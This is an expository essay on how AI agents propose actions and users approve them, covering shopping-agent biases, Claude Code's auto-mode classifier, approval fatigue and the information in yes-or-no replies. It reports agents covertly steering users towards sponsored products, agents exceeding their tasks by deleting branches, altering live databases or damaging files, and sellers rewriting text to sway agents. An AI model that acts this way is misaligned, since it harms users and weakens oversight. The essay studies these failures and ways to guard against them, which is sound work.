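The objection is partly right, because an agent with no aim of its own won't search for the worst plan that the user would tolerate. But the user can still end up away from their ideal without anyone wanting that outcome. Suppose a comparison site lists large plans first and the agent reads only the first page, where every plan is close to 50. The agent proposes 50. The user, whose ideal is 30 and whose fallback is 0, accepts because 50 is 20 points from the ideal and the fallback is 30 points from it. The skewed search has moved the outcome away from the user's ideal, as an agent's own aim could have, and in both cases the user accepts because the proposal is better than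 the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal's argument doesn't require a selfish proposer either. They noted that a school superintendent who asks for a large budget may sincerely believe it is good for the community.

The agent's motive does affect which remedy works. A self-interested agent that learns of a firm threshold will adjust its proposal to meet it. An agent with a skewed search may keep proposing 50 until someone changes where it looks or tells it the threshold. But its proposals don't get worse when the user's fallback gets worse, because it isn't trying to exploit the user's position.

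Some agents do serve another party's interests, because the company that operates them has instructed them to. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 regular eBook readers browsed a catalogue and chose one book to receive. Some used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chat model, which in some versions had instructions to steer them towards sponsored books, either openly or secretly. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), active persuasion made people substantially more likely to choose a sponsored book than the search page did. When the experimenters let people choose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, however, they found no significant drop in how many kept it, so the experiments didn't show that steering left people with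 books they valued less.

### What shopping agents select

Researchers have also measured the skew in agents that have no such instructions. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) built ABxLab, a system that alters web pages before an agent sees them. They gave 17 language models a simulated online shop with two similar products open in separate tabs, and asked each model to put the better one in the basket. In some trials they added a line under one product's title saying, for instance, that it was a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site. They ran more than 80,000 trials on sets of 50 product pairs, and 30 people made 50 choices each for comparison.

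The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of selection. The last column covers trials in which the two products had the same rating and price.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line | Added line, products matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 | +53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 | +55.9 |
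| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 | +55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 | Not tested |

A preference for higher ratings or lower prices isn't a fault in itself, and many users would want it. The size of the effect is more worrying, because the ratings of paired products never differed by more than ten points out of a hundred, and customer ratings are a poor guide to quality. The effects of order and added text are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, chose the product shown first almost every time. A user who received its proposal would see one reasonable product and couldn't tell that the choice had depended on the order of two browser tabs.

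Users can counteract some of this by saying what they want. When Cherep and colleagues told the agents that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the added lines lost nearly all of their effect. But the models treated stated preferences as all or nothing. Once they read that the user was on a tight budget, they chose mainly on price and gave other qualities little weight. A user who mentions one concern may therefore reduce one skew but introduce another.

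The order of results matters in larger selections too. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models a page of eight products in two rows and shuffled the positions. All three models favoured the top row, but their column preferences differed. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 was almost nine times as likely to pick a product at the top left as an identical one at the bottom right. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a user could start receiving different proposals without changing anything.

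Whoever arranges the page or writes the product descriptions therefore holds part of the proposer's power. Allouah and colleagues had another AI agent rewrite sellers' descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents. One round of rewriting significantly raised a product's share of purchases in a quarter of the tests, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the model. All the models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

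### Choices that narrow over time

A small skew that hardly matters in one decision can add up when an agent makes many. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examined how agents affect both how unusual a person's choices are compared with other people's and how varied those choices are.

They used data from 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, they made 50 pairs of pages the user already followed and asked GPT-4o to pick one from each pair. A generic version of the agent received no information about the user, while a personalised version received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. The researchers compared the agent's picks with random picks from the same pairs.

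Both versions of the agent favoured popular pages. The generic agent made users' selections less distinctive by 0.21 standard deviations and the personalised one by 0.08. The personalised agent reduced the variety of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21 for the generic one. These effects are small, but they appeared even though the user had already chosen to follow every page on offer. A user asked to approve the agent's picks one at a time would therefore have had little reason to refuse any of them, and the overall selection would still have shifted.

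In a second study, Matz and colleagues asked 348 people to choose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 titles each, and compared their 12,097 choices with those of agents based on GPT-5-mini. The generic agent's selections were 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own, though somewhat more varied. The personalised agent had a summary of each person's ChatGPT history. Its selections were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own, but the titles in them were 0.18 standard deviations more similar to one another. The spread across genres was about the same.

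The direction of the skew therefore depends on how the developer builds the agent, and personalisation doesn't simply remove it. Agents that picked titles one at a time narrowed the selection more than agents that picked the whole list at once. People in the study could browse the full catalogue, and reordering the titles barely changed how distinctive or varied their choices were. A user who sees one proposal at a time can't make up for a skewed order by browsing, or tell from any single proposal that the selection is narrowing.

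## The view that approving each action no longer works

The previous two views assume that the user reads each proposal and compares it with the fallback. That is plausible for someone booking a trip, who answers one question at the end of the task, but a coding agent can ask for approval hundreds of times a day. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start by default in "auto mode", in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode has since become the default for anyone running an up-to-date version in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code.

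Anthropic argued that users had come to approve prompts out of habit and that the automated check stopped more dangerous commands than people did. It also reported that, by June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would usually run with no review.

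Independent evidence supports this view. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval contributed to the damage. Users turn on automatic approval despite the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare people with the check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

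The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands were stopped by both, by only one, or by neither.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
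| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Routine human review would have added so little because the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

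But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had just started still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had stayed that alert throughout, the overall share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 13.6% to only about 17%. Most of the misses must have had some other cause, such as habits that the testers brought with them or prompts that contained too little information.

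When an approval prompt doesn't explain what a command does, even a well-rested user may be unable to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its 290 reports to prompts that showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information.

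It is hard to know how closely the results match ordinary work. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk, but people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. Anthropic also sells the product and advertises that teams using auto mode produce about 25% more code changes. Still, to match the check, users at work would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Motivation alone seems unlikely to explain a difference that large.

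The software developer Simon Willison (2026), writing on *Simon Willison's Weblog* the day after the announcement, agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He noted that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. Willison preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which makes the quality of any approval step less important.

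### Evidence from everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. The company takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex. But careful users would also approve nearly every command if almost all of them were safe. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that repeated approval may reflect a need to keep work moving, as well as habit or fatigue.

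Researchers can't use an acceptance rate to tell these explanations apart unless they also vary the proposals, as Anthropic did by planting dangerous commands. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin used a coin flip to decide which of two defensible options an agent favoured. Experts still followed the agent 86% of the time, so better proposals can't explain their agreement.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic treats this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. Some of the gap could reflect the size of a plan. If a user objected to any given step 3% of the time, a plan with 16 steps would contain at least one objectionable step about 39% of the time (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39). The user would then reject far more plans without examining each step more closely. Refusing a plan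 is also a convenient way to ask for changes, since the agent hasn't started work yet.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded the sessions for harm and judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

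The result agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where serious harm may be more likely regardless of who approves the commands. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If the systems flag auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the share of flagged auto mode sessions with serious harm will fall even if the amount of harm stays the same.

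### What happens after the check blocks an action

Auto mode is still a propose-and-accept protocol, but a classifier now makes most of the approval decisions. The classifier is a language model instructed to separate safe actions from dangerous ones. In the design Anthropic described in March, the agent needs no approval to read or search files, or to edit files inside the project folder, since the user can review those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. The classifier first makes a quick decision, blocking if in doubt. If it decides to block, it examines the action again, this time reasoning through the case.

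The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which Anthropic removed so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete branches from the remote server. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

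When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the decision. The agent can then propose another action. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval by the user. If the agent is running in a script, with no user to ask, the program stops instead.

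False alarms disrupt work less when the agent can try again. In a sample of 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' work, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, or about 40. If ten actions in such a sample were dangerous, the classifier would stop about nine of them at the 89% rate from the experiment, and around four-fifths of its blocks would be false alarms. The agent can usually find another way to do the task after a false alarm, without interrupting the user.

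The same persistence can annoy users when they are the ones who refuse. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. This is useful if the user objected to one step, but it can feel like overreach if the user objected to the agent's goal.

The classifier also lets some dangerous actions through. Anthropic tested it on 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

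Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so attentive users do catch actions of this kind. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and in August the company still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. According to OwnYourAI's *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test with deliberately ambiguous instructions found a miss rate of 81%, largely because file edits never reached the classifier.

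Even a perfect classifier of this kind would do only part of the user's job. It checks only for dangerous or unauthorised actions, so it would pass a safe but needlessly complicated bug fix. Auto mode therefore leaves proposer power intact and gives users fewer chances to notice how the agent uses it.

### Pilots and management by consent

Aviation researchers documented similar failures long before coding agents existed. Under "management by consent", an automated system proposes a goal or an action and goes ahead only if the operator agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to clearances, air traffic control's instructions about matters such as route and altitude. Every descent contained a conflict that should have led the pilot to reject the proposed action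 or intervene.

Some conflicts were in the clearance itself, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft's current one (Olson and Sarter, 1999, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*). In other cases, the clearance was reasonable but the automation carried it out badly, for instance by doing more or less than the pilot expected. The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure. They were particularly bad at noticing faulty execution, most of all when the automation did more than they expected.

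Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, offers an explanation. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check the readings that would confirm what they expect, so they often overlook changes elsewhere. For example, some flight computers delete the altitude restrictions for the descent when a pilot selects a new runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land in the opposite direction, but not if it is only switching to a parallel runway. Pilots who don't expect the deletion often don't check for it.

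Coding agents create the same difficulty when they do more than the user asked. In one incident that Anthropic recorded internally, an agent tried to change a live database on its own initiative, which the user hadn't intended. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that went beyond the task while staying within their permissions. A user who asked for a bug fix will probably check whether the bug is gone, but may not look for an unrelated change to a settings file.

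Telling users to be more suspicious may not help much. In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, Olson (1999) found that low trust in automation and high trust in air traffic control both contributed to poor detection. A second reviewer may not help much either. Olson notes that the second crew member catches relatively few errors because both pilots have a similar picture of what the aircraft is doing.

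These pilots flew eight descents and didn't answer hundreds of prompts, so approval fatigue probably doesn't explain their mistakes. Olson and Sarter attributed the mistakes to poor feedback from the automation and the pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. If users of coding agents have the same problems, asking them less often will save time but won't by itself make their remaining decisions much better.

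### Redesigning the approval step around the user

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, agree that people oversee agents badly, but they blame the way developers build and deploy the agents. They argue that developers concentrate on speed and output, leave the checking to users, and give them almost none of the tools they need to do it well. The problem gets worse with time, because people who rely on automation get out of practice at the task and lose track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the most capable systems leave their operators least prepared for an emergency. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce work that is easy to approve without much thought.

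The amount of material to review is also growing quickly. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the software and to the way people work with it. The software could prompt users to record their own view before the agent makes a recommendation, so that the recommendation influences them less. When the stakes are high, it could prompt users to state what assumption their approval rests on, or offer several options. It could also group related actions so that users can judge them together. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit personally from approving something.

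Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices. Anthropic's experiment worked similarly, but the company used the results to argue for replacing the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues would treat a missed error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. They also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that discourage overreliance on AI.

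The diagnosis has better support than the remedies. Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test their proposals, and much of the research they cite concerns other kinds of automation or AI tools. Even if their measures tripled the share of dangerous commands that the testers caught, that share would rise to only about 41%, less than half of the automated check's 89%.

Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that the problem will fade as users adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan, which is much harder to follow. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are changing. Experience may help only slowly. Olson reports that pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in their current aircraft were the least likely to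 notice when an automated system behaved inappropriately, perhaps because they had forgotten some of their training and hadn't yet seen enough to make up for it.

The two sides agree on much in practice. Mitchell and colleagues propose automated checks as one remedy and want to save human attention for decisions that need judgement, while Anthropic still wants people to review the riskiest changes. Many developers may already work this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers did little monitoring while their agents ran, but that they began overseeing them well before assigning a task, for example when configuring the agent, and reviewed the finished work.

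The main disagreement is about how well people will handle the few decisions they are still asked to make. When Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks, the user may not have looked at the task for an hour. An unusual prompt might get more attention than the fiftieth routine one, but the user also has to work out what the agent has been doing. Anthropic's experiment can't settle this because its testers were answering a steady stream of prompts.

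A simulator study that Olson describes gives some reason for concern. Pilots using a system that automatically loaded clearances into the flight computer knew less about the aircraft's current state than other pilots did, and were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or in the wrong way, and some started looking for a fault in the autopilot.

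## The view that a yes or no tells the agent too little

Even if the user reads every proposal carefully and never gets tired, the agent learns only whether the user accepted one option. Researchers who study how machines learn people's preferences see this as a weakness of the yes-or-no reply itself.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg's proof in favour of a simple yes or no doesn't rebut this objection, because it applies only to an agent that already knows what the user will accept. An agent that books a trip for a stranger may have little information about the stranger's preferences except the replies.

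### How much a reply can convey

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, as with a fair coin toss. A yes or no that the agent could have predicted conveys less.

If the user accepts a proposal with probability *p*, the average information in the reply is at most its entropy:

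H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest, at one bit, when *p* is a half, and falls to zero when the agent is certain of the answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which gives an entropy of 0.19 bits, and reject 39% of plans, which gives 0.96 bits. One reply to a plan can therefore convey about as much as five replies to permission prompts.

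At an acceptance rate of 97%, a yes conveys only 0.04 bits of information while a no conveys about 5, a large difference that the average hides. A developer who wants an agent to learn from its permission prompts should therefore look mainly at the rare refusals.

All these figures are upper limits, because entropy counts everything that makes a reply unpredictable, including slips and habitual clicks, which carry no information about what the user wants. If a user decided on every proposal by tossing a coin, each reply would carry a full bit of entropy but no information about their preferences.

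A menu allows a more informative reply than a yes or no. Picking one of eight options conveys up to three bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves the general limit of log₂ *N* bits for a choice among *N* candidates, and applies it to a developer who picks the best of several training runs. It also notes that a few bits can correspond to a large difference in quality. Similarly, a no that stops an agent from deleting a database conveys only a few bits, but it may save months of work. Bits measure how fast an agent can learn what the user wants, not how much harm a refusal prevents.

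### Finding one option among 64

Suppose an agent has found 64 options, the user will accept only one of them, and the agent has no idea which. Identifying it takes six bits of information, since 2⁶ = 64. An agent that proposes the options one at a time needs 32.5 proposals on average, while one that can ask questions such as "Do you want to leave before noon?" needs six questions if each splits the remaining options in half.

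The one-at-a-time search is slow because each failed guess rules out only one option. The first rejection leaves 63 of the 64 options and conveys log₂(64/63), or about 0.02 bits. After 32 rejections, half of the options remain, so the agent has learned no more than it could have from one question that split the options in half.

| What the agent asks | Average information in the first reply | Average number of replies needed |
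|---|---|---|
| "Do you want this option?" | 0.12 bits | 32.5 |
| "Do you want one of these eight, or none?" | 0.92 bits | 4.5 |
| A yes-or-no question that halves the set | 1 bit | 6 |
| "Which of these eight groups is it in?" | 3 bits | 2 |

The agent learns slowly because each reply concerns a single finished proposal. The halving questions also get a yes or a no, so a short reply isn't a problem in itself.

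The menu of eight conveys less than three bits at first because the answer is usually "none". It requires fewer replies but not less reading, since a user who goes through 4.5 menus reads 36 options, slightly more than with one proposal at a time. Questions about groups of options are much more efficient, but users have to be able to say which features matter to them. Many people can't do this, even if they can recognise a hotel they like.

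The example is also harder than most real tasks. If the user would accept any of eight options out of the 64, the agent needs only about seven proposals on average. But it stops at the first acceptable option, which is the user's favourite only one time in eight, and it doesn't learn from the yes that the user would have accepted seven others. A good first guess helps more. If an agent knows the user well enough to be right nine times out of ten, the user will rarely have to answer a second time, so it hardly matters that a refusal carries little information.

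### What a no can mean

In the example with 64 options, a no always means the option is wrong. Real users also refuse for other reasons. The table lists five reasons a user might refuse a coding agent's request to update a database, and a sensible next step for each.

| Why the user refuses | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|
| The update changes the wrong records | Propose a different update |
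| A colleague is using the database until six | Propose the same update after six |
| The prompt doesn't explain what the command does | Describe the same update more clearly |
| The agent made a mistake earlier and the user no longer trusts it | Offer a trial run on a copy of the data |
| The user expects the agent to find a safer method | Look for the safer method |

A bare no doesn't tell the agent which of the five reasons applies. If they are equally likely, the agent would need another 2.3 bits to know. The update itself may be fine in every case except the first. A user may even refuse an acceptable offer as a bargaining tactic.

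An agent that treats every no as a judgement of the option can therefore discard the right answer. Suppose the user turns down the right option out of the 64 one time in ten, because it comes at a bad moment or is poorly described. An agent that never repeats a proposal will then go through the whole list and fail in one search out of ten. Repeating proposals would avoid this but annoy users who meant what they said.

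### Treating a no as a choice

The agent can reduce the ambiguity by considering what the user chose over the proposal. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret many kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For instance, a person who switches off a robot has chosen for it to stay where it is rather than carry on.

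Their model assumes that people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. Applied to a proposal, it gives the probability of a refusal as

P(no) = e^(β*a*) / (e^(β*a*) + e^(β*x*))

Here *x* is what the proposal is worth to the user, *a* is what the alternative is worth, and β describes how reliably the user picks the better of the two. The user chooses at random when β is zero and almost always picks the better option when β is very large.

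The agent can then update its beliefs with Bayes' rule. For each theory about the user, it multiplies the theory's earlier probability by the chance that a user who fits it would have said no, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

The hard part is deciding which alternative the user compared the proposal with. The obvious candidate is the fallback, but Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people rewarded or punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A no would then mean "worse than I expected", and the alternative would be whatever the user had in mind.

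The choice of alternative can change what the agent should do next. Suppose the user refuses the dawn flight to Lisbon, and the agent has three theories about them. The user may mind early starts, have no strong objection to the package, or no longer want to travel. On a scale where the fallback is worth 0, the packages have these values:

| Theory about the user | Dawn package | Afternoon package |
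|---|---|---|
| Minds early starts | 1 | 3 |
| Has no strong objection | 3 | 2 |
| No longer wants to travel | −2 | −2 |

With β set to 1, the refusal changes the agent's beliefs as follows.

| Theory about the user | Before the no | If the alternative was the fallback | If the user expected the afternoon package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minds early starts | 35% | 45% | 61% |
| Has no strong objection | 55% | 13% | 29% |
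| No longer wants to travel | 10% | 42% | 10% |

If the user was comparing the flight with the fallback, there is a 42% chance that they no longer want to travel, so the agent should check whether the trip is still on. If the user expected an afternoon flight, the agent should propose one. The click is the same in both cases, and the agent can't observe which comparison the user made. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess about the implied options can lead to worse inferences.

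The formula also fits habitual approval poorly. Lowering β moves the acceptance rate towards 50%, but a user who approves by reflex accepts nearly everything. Unless a developer modelled that habit separately, the agent would treat it as evidence of satisfaction.

Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of feedback a person chooses is informative. If users can edit a proposal but reject it instead, they probably think it isn't worth fixing. The agent can't infer this from a strict yes-or-no prompt, because a user who wanted one small change would also have to say no. Letting users make corrections can therefore make a rejection without comment more informative.

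### When one no rules out many options

A refusal tells the agent much more when the options lie along a line and the agent knows how the user's preferences relate to it. In the cloud-storage example, the fallback is 0 and the user accepts any plan up to twice their ideal point. If the user refuses a plan of 60, their ideal point must be below 30. An agent that thought every ideal point from 0 to 100 was equally likely can then rule out 70% of them. That refusal conveys 1.7 bits, compared with 0.02 for the first rejection among 64 unordered options.

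Prices work the same way. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, a test in which AI agents bargain with a simulated buyer or seller that has a secret reservation value, the worst price it would agree to. From the halfway point of the negotiation, the simulated party may walk away, but only from an offer worse than its reservation value. If a simulated buyer walks away from £640, the agent can rule out every reservation value of £640 or more.

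An ordinary refusal is weaker evidence. The simulated party often answers an acceptable offer with a counter-offer, especially early in the negotiation. With the default settings, ten rounds and a moderately urgent counterpart, an opening offer that beats the reservation value by a tenth of the price range has only about a 43% chance of acceptance. When the simulated party turns down such an offer, the agent should lower its estimate of what the other side would accept, but it can't rule anything out. The walk-away gives certainty but ends the negotiation, so the agent can use what it learned only if it meets the same party again.

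A yes to a real offer also ends the search, because the deal closes at that price. In principle, an agent could find the highest of 64 prices that a buyer would pay with six yes-or-no answers, by always asking about the middle of the remaining range. This works only if the agent can ask hypothetical questions before it proposes anything.

TERMS-Bench also gives reason to doubt that more information would be enough. Zhang and colleagues asked 13 language models to estimate the other party's hidden traits while bargaining. None of the leading models' estimates became more accurate overall during the ten rounds. The largest errors were in judging whether the other party was conciliatory, neutral or aggressive.

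The researchers then gave some models the exact probabilities that an ideal reasoner would calculate from the evidence so far. This closed 18% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.6's results and a calculated optimum, but only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results worse. Newer models may do better, but a fuller reply is of limited use to an agent that can't turn what it knows into a better proposal.

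### What experiments with richer feedback found

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models revise their work after a failure. In one set of 30 tasks, five models had to apply specialist knowledge and meet a list of requirements. They had up to five attempts at each task, with different feedback between attempts. Of the requirements a model missed on its first attempt, the researchers counted how many it met in its best later attempt.

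| What the model received after a failed attempt | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with each attempt starting afresh | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the fact that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that couldn't see the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that could see them | 73.8% |

Telling the agent only that its answer had failed was no more useful than having it start again. A written critique was no better unless its writer knew what the task required, so the benefit came from what the feedback said rather than its length. Users usually know more about what they want than an uninformed critic does. But they may explain it less precisely than a model given the grading criteria, so 73.8% is probably optimistic for ordinary written replies.

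In coding, by contrast, a bare "failed" raised the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with independent attempts. Yen and colleagues attribute this to the model's ability to work out why its code had failed. Two weaker models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash, gained little or nothing. Stronger models may therefore need less explanation when they can find the fault by reasoning about the task, but reasoning about flight times won't reveal that a particular user hates early starts.

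Models also failed to use some of the detailed feedback they received. In one task, GPT-5.2 was supposed to advise on side jobs and decline other questions, but it answered a user who asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant. The feedback pointed out the mistake, but its revision still argued about painting and changed only the side job it recommended. Yen and colleagues used another model to grade 842 revisions across four sets of tasks. By its grading, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. Even revisions that addressed all of it often failed, because they broke a requirement that the earlier answer had met.

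In *Seq@K*, automated graders and models gave the feedback, so it required no human effort. The same is true of *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), in which agents wrote programs to compete in games. In all three games, agents that saw detailed replays wrote stronger programs than agents that learned only whether they had won.

*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which is about people working with robots, describes binary ratings as quick and easy to give but notes that a robot needs more of them to learn.

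Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Beyond Labels*. Their program learned to tell words with positive associations from words with negative ones. In the simplest version, it showed a person one word at a time and asked for a label. In another, the person picked the most positive or most negative of four words and labelled it, which conveys up to three bits. In the richest version, the person ranked all four words and marked where the positive ones ended. This reply can take 120 forms, so it conveys up to 6.9 bits.

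The table shows what the program needed to classify 75% of words correctly. The last column is the time per reply multiplied by the number of replies.

| Kind of reply | Time per reply | Replies needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the dividing line | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

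Ranking reduced the number of replies by 85% but the total time by only 42%, and picking one word was slightly faster overall. Picking from ten words taught the program more per reply than picking from three, but less per second. The times came from experiments with people, but the replies that trained the program came from simulated annotators based on existing data. The totals therefore leave out fatigue, which might be worse after an hour of ranking words than after an hour of labeling them.

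*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) reports a study in which people gave the replies. About 450 people each made 20 choices between two responses to a moral dilemma, and another 449 did the same with pairs of films. After each choice, some participants saw what the program had inferred about them, such as that they liked emotional films. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change its strength.

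The extra feedback made the program slightly better at predicting choices it hadn't seen. Confirming or removing inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for the dilemmas and made no significant difference for the films. Changing their strength added 2.3 points for the dilemmas and 2.6 for the films. The benefit was largest when the program had seen only a few choices, as is usual for an agent with a new user.

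Wojtowicz and colleagues learned more from the same binary choices by interpreting them differently. A program that used only a few meaningful qualities, such as humour or suspense, was 8.1 points more accurate on dilemmas and 6.8 on films than one that used the same number of random features. This suggests that a developer can learn more from a yes or no without asking the user for anything else, though random features are a weak comparison and a standard statistical method did as well on films.

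In the film study, participants who gave richer feedback by confirming or removing inferences clearly preferred the resulting summary of their tastes, although it predicted their choices no better. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an agent has learned from a longer reply.

*DIANOIA* (2026) goes further and gives a worked example in which the simpler answer is more informative. If a program has a 40% chance of being correct, a reliable pass-or-fail test removes all 0.971 bits of uncertainty about whether it works, while a language model's written evaluation, with assumed error rates of 10% and 15%, removes only 0.446 bits. The calculation counts only the evaluation's verdict, not any useful explanation, but it shows how errors can cancel the advantage of a longer answer.

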